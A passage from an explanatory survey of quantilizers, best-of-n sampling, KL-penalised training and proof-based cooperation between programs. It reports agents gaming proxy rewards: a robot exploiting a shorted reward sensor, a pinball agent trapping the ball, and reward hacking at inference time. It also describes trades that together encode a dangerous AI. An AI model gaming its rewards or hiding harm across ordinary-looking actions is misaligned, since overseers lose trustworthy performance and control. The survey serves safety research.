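| Maximiser | 100% | 1.00 | −4.00 |

The 0.1-quantilizer takes the catastrophic action one time in a hundred, because that action is one of the top hundred it picks from at random. It does so ten times as often as a person would, but its better choices the rest of the time more than make up for the extra risk. At *q* = 0.01, the extra risk cancels the whole gain.

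The best value of *q* depends on the hidden cost, which the designers don't know. If the cost were 500 instead of 5, the person would only break even and the 0.1-quantilizer would average about −4. With the kind of disaster that worries alignment researchers, the expected cost would stay low only if the disaster were already extremely rare under the base distribution.

*Another view of quantilizers* derives the same rule by instead assuming that the score overestimates the true value only slightly on average over the base distribution, but that an adversary chooses which actions the errors affect. The best policy is then to quantilize, or to do nothing if even a quantilizer can't guarantee a positive result.

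Researchers might compare an agent's value function with human values before they deploy it. Suppose both functions are continuous and run from 0 to 1, and the agent passes if they differ by more than *α* with probability less than *β* on states of the world drawn from some test distribution. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, August 2026) proves that, however strict the test, some value function will pass it and still lead to the worst possible outcome when the agent maximises it. The proof adds a very thin spike to the value function at the worst state. The test states will rarely fall on the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser will reach it.

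Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as a possible way forward but prove nothing about them. Taylor's bound supplies a guarantee almost immediately. If the quantilizer's base distribution is the test distribution, it lands on a state with a large error with probability at most *β*/*q*, so

average true value ≥ average score − *α* − *β*/*q*

With *α* = 0.01, *β* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.1, the agent loses at most 0.02. This bound holds only if the agent chooses among states drawn from the distribution that the researchers tested, which a real agent might not be able to do.

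### When the bound fails

Taylor's proof assumes that the hidden cost is never negative. In other words, an action can be much worse than its score but not better. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens without this assumption. The true reward is now the score plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. The human demonstrations are assumed to be decent, in that their average hidden reward is not too low. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how extreme the hidden reward can be:

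| Hidden reward | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Limited above, unlimited below | Quantilize |
| Limited below, unlimited above | Maximise the score or imitate |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitate |

A set of demonstrations can have decent average utility even if it includes terrible actions, as long as wonderful ones offset them. A quantilizer might keep the terrible actions, make them 1/*q* times as likely and drop the wonderful ones. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it acknowledged that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. That could easily be true of everyday human behaviour, since small acts can have enormous consequences and a superintelligent agent might be able to predict which ones will.

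*When to use quantilization*, a forum post about the same theorems, concludes that only imitation is safe in theory for fully general, autonomous tasks. Quantilizers might still suit narrower tasks where doing slightly better than a person is enough and where the person has put everything important into the score or the demonstrations. The agent must also not make rare, very large benefits less likely. The post describes quantilization as one of the best innovations in AI safety but leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

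Carey points out that an obvious alternative, maximising a weighted sum of the score and a bonus for imitating people, provides no comparable guarantee. Such an agent can still settle on a single action, and when the range of actions is continuous, the demonstrations place no limit on the hidden harm that action could do.

### Tests with corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In a gridworld experiment, an agent trained by Q-learning, a standard method, averaged an observed reward of 0.923 but a true reward of 0.0085.

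Their quantilizing agent first explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least *δ*, and stays there. The robot would find many ways to get a high reward, and the shower would be only one of them.

Suppose that a fraction *s* of the states have a corrupted reward, and that at least a fraction 1 − *δ* of all states have a reward of *δ* or more. In the worst case, all the corrupted states are among those the agent draws from and are worth nothing. Its average true reward is then at least

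*δ* × (1 − *s*/(1 − *δ*))

This is highest when *δ* = 1 − √*s*, where it equals (1 − √*s*)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupted, the agent gets at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises its observed reward can end up with almost nothing.

The agent has nobody to imitate, so its safety depends entirely on the assumption that good states far outnumber corrupted ones. It must also be able to stay in whichever state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues defined a version for agents that must keep moving, but they described it as unsuitable for practical use, partly because the agent would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

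They also showed that acting randomly is not enough. Suppose one action leads to a good state with a reward of 0.99, while 99 other actions lead to a corrupted state whose reward appears to be 1 but is really 0. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupted state. The quantilizing agent chooses at random between the two states rather than among the hundred actions, so it ends up in the good state half the time.

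### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey's experiments were closer to Taylor's design because they used human players as the base distribution. They covered three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit:

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the reward optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line |
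| Hopper | 3,835 | How far a one-legged robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | The game's score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

The true goals were to finish quickly in Mountain Car, to stay upright and move forward in Hopper, and to score well in Video Pinball without trapping the ball. To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%, and trained a neural network to imitate them. For comparison, another network imitated all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learner maximised the proxy.

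The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the reinforcement learner in all three tasks, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, where human players who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation, but quantilizers with a larger *q* did not improve much on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

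Video Pinball was the only task where the hidden reward had an upper limit and the theorem applied, so it should have been the best case. But lowering *q* did not consistently raise the game score, although it would in a true quantilizer. The networks were probably poor approximations of one, since the top 1% of 380 demonstrations is only about four games. The result is therefore weak evidence against the theorem, but it illustrates a practical problem with setting *q* low, since doing so discards nearly all the training data.

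### Finding a safe base distribution

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If a tenth of the actions in it are disastrous, a 0.1-quantilizer may choose a disaster every time. Demski and Garrabrant note the advantage that designers can trust the distribution as a whole without trusting any individual action in it.

They also warn that solving one form of Goodhart's law does not solve the others. Quantilizers target the form where a proxy breaks down at extreme values. In another form, other agents deliberately manipulate the proxy, and they may wait until testing is over to do so. Taylor's bound holds even if an adversary chooses the errors, as long as the errors are small on average under the base distribution, but an adversary that acts after testing could raise that average.

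Drawing from all possible actions with equal probability would not work for most tasks. Nearly every random sequence of motor commands makes a humanoid robot twitch on the floor, so *q* would have to be tiny for the robot to fetch a cup of coffee, and the bound would then be useless. Turner and Tadepalli's theorems on power-seeking also cover quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. If most outcomes require power, a quantilizer that gives every outcome equal weight will tend to favour power.

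The usual proposal is to learn the distribution from people, but a commenter on the idea described a difficulty with this. A very good model of a person might predict a single action with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer nothing to choose from. A worse model would offer more variety, but the extra actions would reflect the model's mistakes rather than what the person might do.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human text. The designers could ask it to describe how a good person would accomplish some task, sample several descriptions and keep the best. A single sample should be about as safe as a random good person, and about as capable. With many samples, the model might produce the work of a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life. It might also imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be such a biologist, since the model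 gives that some small probability too. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

A commenter replied that the point of a quantilizer is to be safer than an agent that isn't based on such a model. That is a reasonable defence of Taylor's proposal, which she presented as an alternative to maximisers. The same commenter thought the burden of filtering mattered less than the possibility that the training distribution was itself unsafe.

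### Repeated choices

Taylor's bound covers one decision, but agents usually make many. If the hidden harms of separate decisions add up, the total is still at most 1/*q* times what the base distribution would cause. The total can exceed that limit when harm depends on a combination of decisions.

An early discussion of quantilizers on MIRI's forum gives the example of an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution makes buying and selling equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. Each trade is ordinary, but together the trades could encode a dangerous AI. Random trading would almost never produce that program. An agent that applied a 0.5-quantilizer to each trade could produce it with certainty, because it can double the probability of each choice from ½ to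 1.

The designers could avoid this by quantilizing over whole sequences of decisions, so that no sequence becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely. But this loses most of the benefit. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, and the score for each is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. A person would total about 500. A 0.1-quantilizer applied to each decision would total about 950. Applied to the whole sequence, it would total only about 516, because high and low scores mostly cancel out over 1,000 decisions, so even the top tenth of sequences score only slightly above average.

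A later post on the Alignment Forum developed a compromise for agents that move between a finite number of states. It assumes that the hidden penalty depends only on which states the agent visits and that penalties add up over time. The best policy is then broadly no harder to compute than an ordinary optimal one. The share-trading example violates the assumption unless the designers include the entire record of past trades in the state.

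### Building a maximiser

MIRI argued that quantilizers need not be as willing as satisficers to build a maximiser, because handing a decision to a maximiser is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely delegate, even when delegating would score higher. Suppose the base distribution matches the behaviour of a person who would build a dangerous maximiser once in a million decisions. A 0.1-quantilizer would then build one at most once in 100,000.

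This is better than anything available for satisficers, but it doesn't make the design reflectively stable. A quantilizer that writes another program won't necessarily write a quantilizer, because it chooses among the programs people would write, and people often write programs that maximise something. The bound is therefore weakest for tasks that people normally delegate to programs. For example, if one in ten human programmers would respond to a request for trading software with a program that maximises profit, and those programs score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer will write one every time.

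### Training a quantilizer

In principle, a quantilizer is easy to build. It draws many actions from the base distribution, scores them and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. But it needs at least about 1/*q* samples to find even one action in that fraction, so a one-in-a-million quantilizer has to generate and score about a million actions for each decision. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that this could compete with training a larger model for longer. A commenter suggested training a second model on the filtered actions to avoid repeating the search, which is roughly what Carey had done with human demonstrations.

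When sampling is too slow, the agent has to search for good actions directly, and it is unclear how to train such an agent. The guarantee covers every possible hidden cost, including costs the designers don't know about and so can't measure. A commenter on Taylor's early work proposed considering only costs that a machine-learning model could learn. One system would choose actions while another searched for a cost function that gave those actions a much higher cost than human ones. Training the two against each other is practical, but it would protect only against harms that the second system could recognise.

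### The comparison with a few bits of output

A LessWrong post called quantilizers a failure on different grounds. It argued that a quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a perfect optimiser whose output is limited to log₂(1/*q*) bits, or about ten bits when *q* is 0.001. According to the post, MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's output and found this unsatisfactory.

The argument has two halves. Write *n* for the number of bits. A strategy that takes *n* bits to describe should make up about one in 2ⁿ of all random strategies. A quantilizer that draws from the top one in 2ⁿ will therefore do at least as well as the best *n*-bit strategy. Conversely, a short program can generate a long list of random strategies, and about one in 2ⁿ of these will be good enough for the quantilizer to choose. The optimiser needs only about *n* bits to state the position of one of them on the list.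 (Both halves ignore a fixed number of extra bits.)

The first half requires a base distribution in which every short strategy is fairly common, as the post's author explained when a reader asked. Human behaviour doesn't meet this requirement, because people don't type random bits. Some short program might do terrible damage if run, but the chance that a person would write it could be far below one in 2ⁿ. A quantilizer based on human behaviour would then be very unlikely to write it, whereas the *n*-bit optimiser could output it directly.

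The second half survives in a modified form. One commenter imagined people steering a robot with a joystick to make coffee and succeeding about half the time. A quantilizer that drew from the top quarter of their attempts would do better. The commenter compared the quantilizer to a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which serve as the random seed for a program that imitates humans. Those two bits select one of four things a person might plausibly have done, which is much less dangerous than two bits of free choice over what a computer does next.

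The post's conclusion therefore doesn't apply to the kind of quantilizer Taylor had in mind. But that kind of quantilizer's abilities are limited. A 0.001-quantilizer based on human behaviour will do roughly as well as the best of a thousand human attempts, so it probably won't solve a problem that nobody would solve in a thousand tries.

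## Whether language-model sampling methods descend from quantilizers

Taking the best of many attempts is also a common way to get better answers from a language model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes *n* answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The scoring model, called a reward model, usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, so its score is a proxy for what people want. The method looks a lot like quantilizing, with the language model as the base distribution. Researchers were using best-of-n sampling within five years of Taylor's paper, which raises the question of whether they got the idea from her.

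### Best-of-n and the cost bound

Best-of-n can only return an answer that the language model wrote in one of its *n* tries. If the model writes answer *y* with probability *γ*(*y*), the chance that *y* turns up at all is at most *n* times that, so

P(*y*) ≤ *n* × *γ*(*y*)

This is the inequality behind Taylor's cost bound, with *q* = 1/*n*. If the base model writes a disastrous answer once in a million tries, best-of-100 returns one at most once in 10,000, however highly the reward model scores it. The same argument applies to any method that returns one of *n* samples, regardless of how it chooses among them.

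Best-of-n only approximates a quantilizer, though. About 35% of the time, best-of-10 returns an answer from outside the top tenth because none of its ten samples falls there. Its answers average the 91st percentile, compared with the 95th for a 0.1-quantilizer with the same bound. In the earlier example with a thousand actions, best-of-10 would take the catastrophic action about 1% of the time, as the 0.1-quantilizer does, but its average true value would be 0.86 instead of 0.90. A system could get closer to a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers and picking at random from the best 100. This still makes no answer more than ten times as likely, but it takes a hundred times as many samples as best-of-10.

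Some developers train a model to imitate the winning answers, which avoids the compute needed for repeated sampling. Meta did this with LLaMA 2, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). The bound then holds only to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

### The KL penalty

The main alternative is to train the language model itself to score well. The usual algorithm is PPO, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain, and developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

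KL = Σ P(*y*) × log(P(*y*)/*γ*(*y*))

This takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and averages it over the answers the trained model gives. If *r*(*y*) is the score and *β* the weight of the penalty, the policy with the highest average score after the penalty is

P(*y*) = *γ*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)/*Z*

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here the factor by which an answer becomes likelier depends on its score, and it has no fixed limit.

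Suppose ordinary answers all score 0, *β* is 0.1, and the base model writes a disastrous answer once in a billion tries. If the reward model mistakenly gives that answer 1.6, the trained model produces it 0.9% of the time, about nine million times as often as the base model does. If the score is 2.3, the trained model produces it 91% of the time. In both cases, best-of-100 sampling would produce it less than once in ten million times.

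The penalty allows this because it is an average, and an answer that the model gives 0.9% of the time contributes little to it. The KL divergence in the first case is only 0.13, whereas best-of-2, which can at most double the chance of a disaster, has a divergence of up to 0.19. The 0.19 comes from the standard formula for best-of-n, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula gives an upper limit, which can be far too high. Making the disaster rarer in the base model barely helps. If it were a thousand times rarer, a policy with a divergence of 0.13 could still produce it about 0.6% of the time, whereas best-of-n's limit on that chance would fall a thousandfold.

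Outlying scores cause the problem. If developers replaced each score with its percentile, from 0 to 1, the best policy under the penalty would make no answer more than about 1/*β* times as likely as under the original model. Much of the theory assumes percentiles, which makes the two methods look more alike than they are. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved that the methods' typical behaviour is nearly the same in a simplified model where *n* grows exponentially with the length of the answers. They only conjecture that the methods also match in atypical behaviour, which would include rare disasters.

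The penalty may not help much with ordinary errors either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxies to predict its preferences. For a given amount of drift, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the gold score.

Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a stricter measure of drift based on the χ²-divergence, which averages the factor instead of its logarithm and so rises sharply when any answer becomes vastly more likely. In the example above, a policy with the same χ²-divergence as best-of-2 could produce the disaster at most once in about 55,000 tries. That limit is much lower than the one the KL penalty guarantees, but still far higher than the one in 500 million for best-of-2 itself.

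### Results with flawed scores

The cost bound is about harm that the base model rarely does. A more common problem is that drawing more samples can make typical answers worse, because the highest-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model has overrated. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

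They present a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once as *n* grows. The theorem is wrong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers whose proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then averages 0.41 at *n* = 1, 0.63 at *n* = 3, 0.29 at *n* = 25 and 0.99 at *n* = 500, so the average changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if the true reward rises and then falls at most once as the proxy score increases, which reasonably describes a reward model that fails only at the highest proxy scores.

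Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for that turning point. From a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, it calculates how strongly answers can be selected by proxy score before the true reward starts to fall. Somebody has to supply the true scores, perhaps from a better judge that is too slow for regular use. HedgeTune can set *n*, or it can tune "soft" best-of-n, which picks among the *n* answers at random with probabilities proportional to exp(*λ* × score). With *λ* = 0 all *n* answers are equally likely, and with a very large *λ* the top-scoring one is almost always picked.

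In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the proxy's ranking of the top answers. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once *n* reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning kept the true reward at its peak in cases where it otherwise rose and then fell. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting ignored the proxy.

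Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, correct the scores instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unlike anything the reward model can judge reliably, so they subtract the error from the score. They call this pessimism, or caution. The table gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model at the best *n*, followed by its accuracy at *n* = 512:

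| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution clearly reduces the damage from a large *n*. But the network was trained only on GSM8K, and on the other two tests dropping the reward model altogether worked best, so much of the gain there seems to come from overriding a poor reward model. Caution also favours answers in the expected format, which helps on tests that require one. It helps less with the problem Taylor had in mind, because a harmful answer may look typical. The probability of such an answer is still at most *n* times its base rate, but at *n* = 512 that limit is not very reassuring.

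In November 2026, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tried best-of-n on a simulated robot arm. The robot's model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted the next five control steps of each and scored them for safety and progress. The researchers then introduced errors into the simulator. They ran 60 tasks ten times each:

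| Selection | Safe completion | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (*n* = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, noisy object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Soft selection, same error | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Best of 75, simulated arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Soft selection, same error | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Best of 75, simulated arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |
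| Soft selection, same error | 52.2% | 7.2% |

On average, selection with a flawed simulator was still slightly better than no selection. The steep declines were in groups of tasks that Khattar and colleagues picked out after seeing the results. In one group, with people nearby and an overly strong simulated arm, safe completion fell from 82% at *n* = 30 to 70% at *n* = 75. The figures for soft selection somewhat overstate its performance, because each comes from whichever of four settings worked well for that error on the same tasks.

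They also counted decisions in which the robot chose an unsafe action that the simulator had predicted to be safe. No filter based on the simulator's predictions could remove these. With noisy positions, the number rose from 95 at *n* = 5 to 161 at *n* = 75, and with the other two errors it rose nearly threefold. These increases were well below the fifteenfold rise that the cost bound permitted. But the bound covers one decision, and an episode could include 40, so harm could build up as in the share-trading example.

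### Priority and influence

Taylor's paper, which MIRI announced in November 2015, came first. Yu and colleagues credit best-of-n to a 2020 paper by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues on summarising text. Khalaf and colleagues cite the same paper and a 2021 one on a web-browsing model. Neither group cites Taylor, nor do Khattar and colleagues.

These reference lists show whom later researchers credit, but they are weaker evidence of what the inventors of best-of-n had read. One of Stiennon's co-authors was Paul Christiano, who had published toy agent designs and could easily have known about quantilizers. But anyone with a model that gives varied answers and a way to score them might think of keeping the best one. Gao and colleagues list "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for the method, and neither term comes from AI alignment. A separate origin is therefore more likely, though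 documents linking Taylor's work to the 2020 work would change that.

The KL penalty also has justifications that don't require a bound on rare disasters. In forum discussions, one researcher called it an optimisation hack, and another valued it for keeping the model exploring and changing slowly enough for the reward model to keep up. The penalty makes training work better, too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which calls the penalty standard and tests a replacement, found that training without any such restraint usually improved only modestly on the starting model.

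Carey reported one independent rediscovery of quantilization, in robotics. In *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models*, Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a network to predict how a simulated two-jointed arm would move. A planner that searched freely for high-scoring movements tended to find ones unlike the training data. The network's predictions were wrong for these movements, so the plans failed when the arm carried them out. They added a second network that generated movements like those in the training data, and the planner searched only among these.

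Mishra and colleagues make the same diagnosis as Taylor, and their second network serves as a base distribution. But their planner takes the best movement it can find instead of sampling from a top fraction, so nothing limits how much more likely a rare movement becomes than under the base distribution. In Taylor's terms, the planner is closer to a quantilizer with *q* near 0, which has no useful bound. Mishra and colleagues also used random movements for the base distribution because their model could predict the results, not because anyone considered the movements safe. The method therefore shares only half of Taylor's idea and has a different purpose, so "rediscovery" is too strong.

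Within alignment, *When to use quantilization* said in 2019 that the idea had received little attention, perhaps because researchers weren't clear about what formal problem it solved that other methods didn't. A later LessWrong commenter answered that the important part was Taylor's proof that no other rule scores higher under the same limit on hidden harm. Staying close to a safe policy mattered less to the commenter, because training on human feedback does that anyway. The commenter considered best-of-n a simpler method that is almost as good, and noted that it and ideal KL-limited training are optimal by similar criteria.

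Best-of-n sampling seems to be poor evidence that anyone adopted the idea of the quantilizer. The method happens to satisfy Taylor's bound, but practitioners don't use the bound. Khalaf and colleagues set *n* where the measured true reward peaks. A designer following Taylor would start from how often the base model does serious harm, decide how much more would be tolerable, and stop raising *n* at that limit, even if the measured reward was still rising.

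## Agents that read each other's source code

The earlier designs concern a single agent and the people who run it. In April 2013, participants at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley considered two agents that meet once and can read each other's programs before they act. The resulting paper was *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so two players who care only about their own payoffs will both defect, and each will get 1 instead of 2.

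Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. So are two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. The two copies cooperate, so both players get 2, while a player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1.

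CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text and ignores behaviour. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy would make the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. Writing one copy in a different programming language would have the same effect. Designers could give each program a list of acceptable opponents, but then they would have to identify every good opponent in advance. A program could also simulate its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

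### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also express facts about programs, because each program can be encoded as a number. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

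It is much less obvious what two FairBots do when they play each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so each proof seems to depend on the other, and both searches seem bound to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question. All of them, like Critch himself, at first gave either a wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

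Both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof that they both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, making its conclusion true. Löb's theorem then shows that such a proof exists. It states that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*.

Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Write □ for "Peano arithmetic can prove that". The argument then has four steps:

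1. □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. This is how the two programs work, and anyone can verify it from their source code.
2. □(*A* and *B*) → □*A* and □*B*. A proof that both cooperate is also a proof that each does.
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). This follows from the first two steps.
4. *A* and *B*. This follows from step 3 by Löb's theorem.

The argument never assumes that the programs are identical, so FairBots in different programming languages cooperate too.

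The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines how the proof works in this case. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence is provable, both agents cooperate". Suppose Ψ is provable. Then the agents can also prove that Ψ is provable. From Ψ and its provability, they can prove that both cooperate, so they do. This shows that if Ψ is provable, both agents cooperate, which is what Ψ states. We have therefore proved Ψ, so Ψ is provable and both agents cooperate.

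The same argument doesn't lead FairBots to defect, because FairBot defects only when its search for a proof fails. Critch and colleagues also studied an agent with the reverse rule, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other because a proof of mutual defection is self-fulfilling for them, even though their rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's.

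### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. FairBot gets 2, when it could safely have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and compare it to going out with a cold and infecting your friends to repay the virus for not making you sicker.

Their solution, PrudentBot, cooperates if it can prove two things: that its opponent will cooperate with it, and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. With the payoffs above, the three designs get:

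| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The second test needs stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in Peano arithmetic with its consistency added as an axiom.

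Barasz and colleagues proved that agents of this general kind need some test involving a third program. An agent that considers only how its opponent treats it can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot if both provably cooperate with it. They also explain that no program can do best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes a particular feature. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

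Barasz and colleagues say they developed the project at the workshop, but it built on earlier work. When Patrick LaVictoire, one of the six authors, announced the paper on LessWrong, he described it as one of three projects to come out of the workshop and also traced it to earlier ideas about decision theory on the site. The paper credits the proof that two FairBots cooperate to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Its main additions were PrudentBot and a general theory of such agents, including a method for calculating what any two of them will do. Two of the authors wrote a program that checked the results.

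### Provers with limited time

The 2014 agents can search through proofs of any length, so no computer could run them. Barasz and colleagues asserted that versions with a suitable limit on proof length would behave the same way. Critch, then at MIRI, proved this for FairBot in 2016. His version searches only proofs of up to *k* characters. He proved a form of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate once *k* is large enough. The proof that they cooperate fits within the limit because its length grows roughly with the number of digits in *k*, which is much slower than *k* itself grows. The result also covers any two programs that each cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the other will.

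PrudentBot is harder to adapt. In 2022 Critch and colleagues were still unsure whether existing logic was adequate for bounded versions of all the 2014 agents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a bounded PrudentBot may have to prove that another program's search fails, and that this proof may need to be longer than any the search considered. Whether the proof must be that long is an open problem.

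Even experts make mistakes about these games. Critch and colleagues set an exercise, marked "easy", about an agent that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They answered that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues showed that it defects. If the agent found a proof of that sentence, it would defect, and the sentence would then be true because its "if" part would be false. Since a proof would make the sentence true, Löb's theorem implies that a proof exists, so the agent defects.

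Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when a bounded FairBot meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot turns it into CUPOD, and swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues had considered this argument but thought it incomplete, because a proof system might not treat the two words alike. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system that does treat them alike, and their answer applies to that system. They formalised the theory in roughly 159,000 lines of code, most of it written by Claude models, and the proof assistant Lean checked every theorem.

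### Simulating instead of proving

Searching for proofs can take impossibly long. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search, so designers can have their agents try the right proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. This works if the designers already know what proof to expect, but it gives up some of the flexibility that made FairBot better than CliqueBot.

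In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a method that needs less computation. His agent cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these agents meet, each simulation may start another, and the chain continues until one program cooperates outright. Every earlier program copies that move, so both agents cooperate. If *ε* is 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average.

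Unlike FairBot, this agent is slightly exploitable. A program that always defects against it gets a payoff of 3 one time in twenty and 1 the rest of the time. That averages 1.1, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating agent and the proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other, so designers don't all have to choose the same method.

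The simple version can run forever when there are more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that an agent with two opponents has to simulate both. With *ε* at 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations can keep growing.

### Language models and visible strategies

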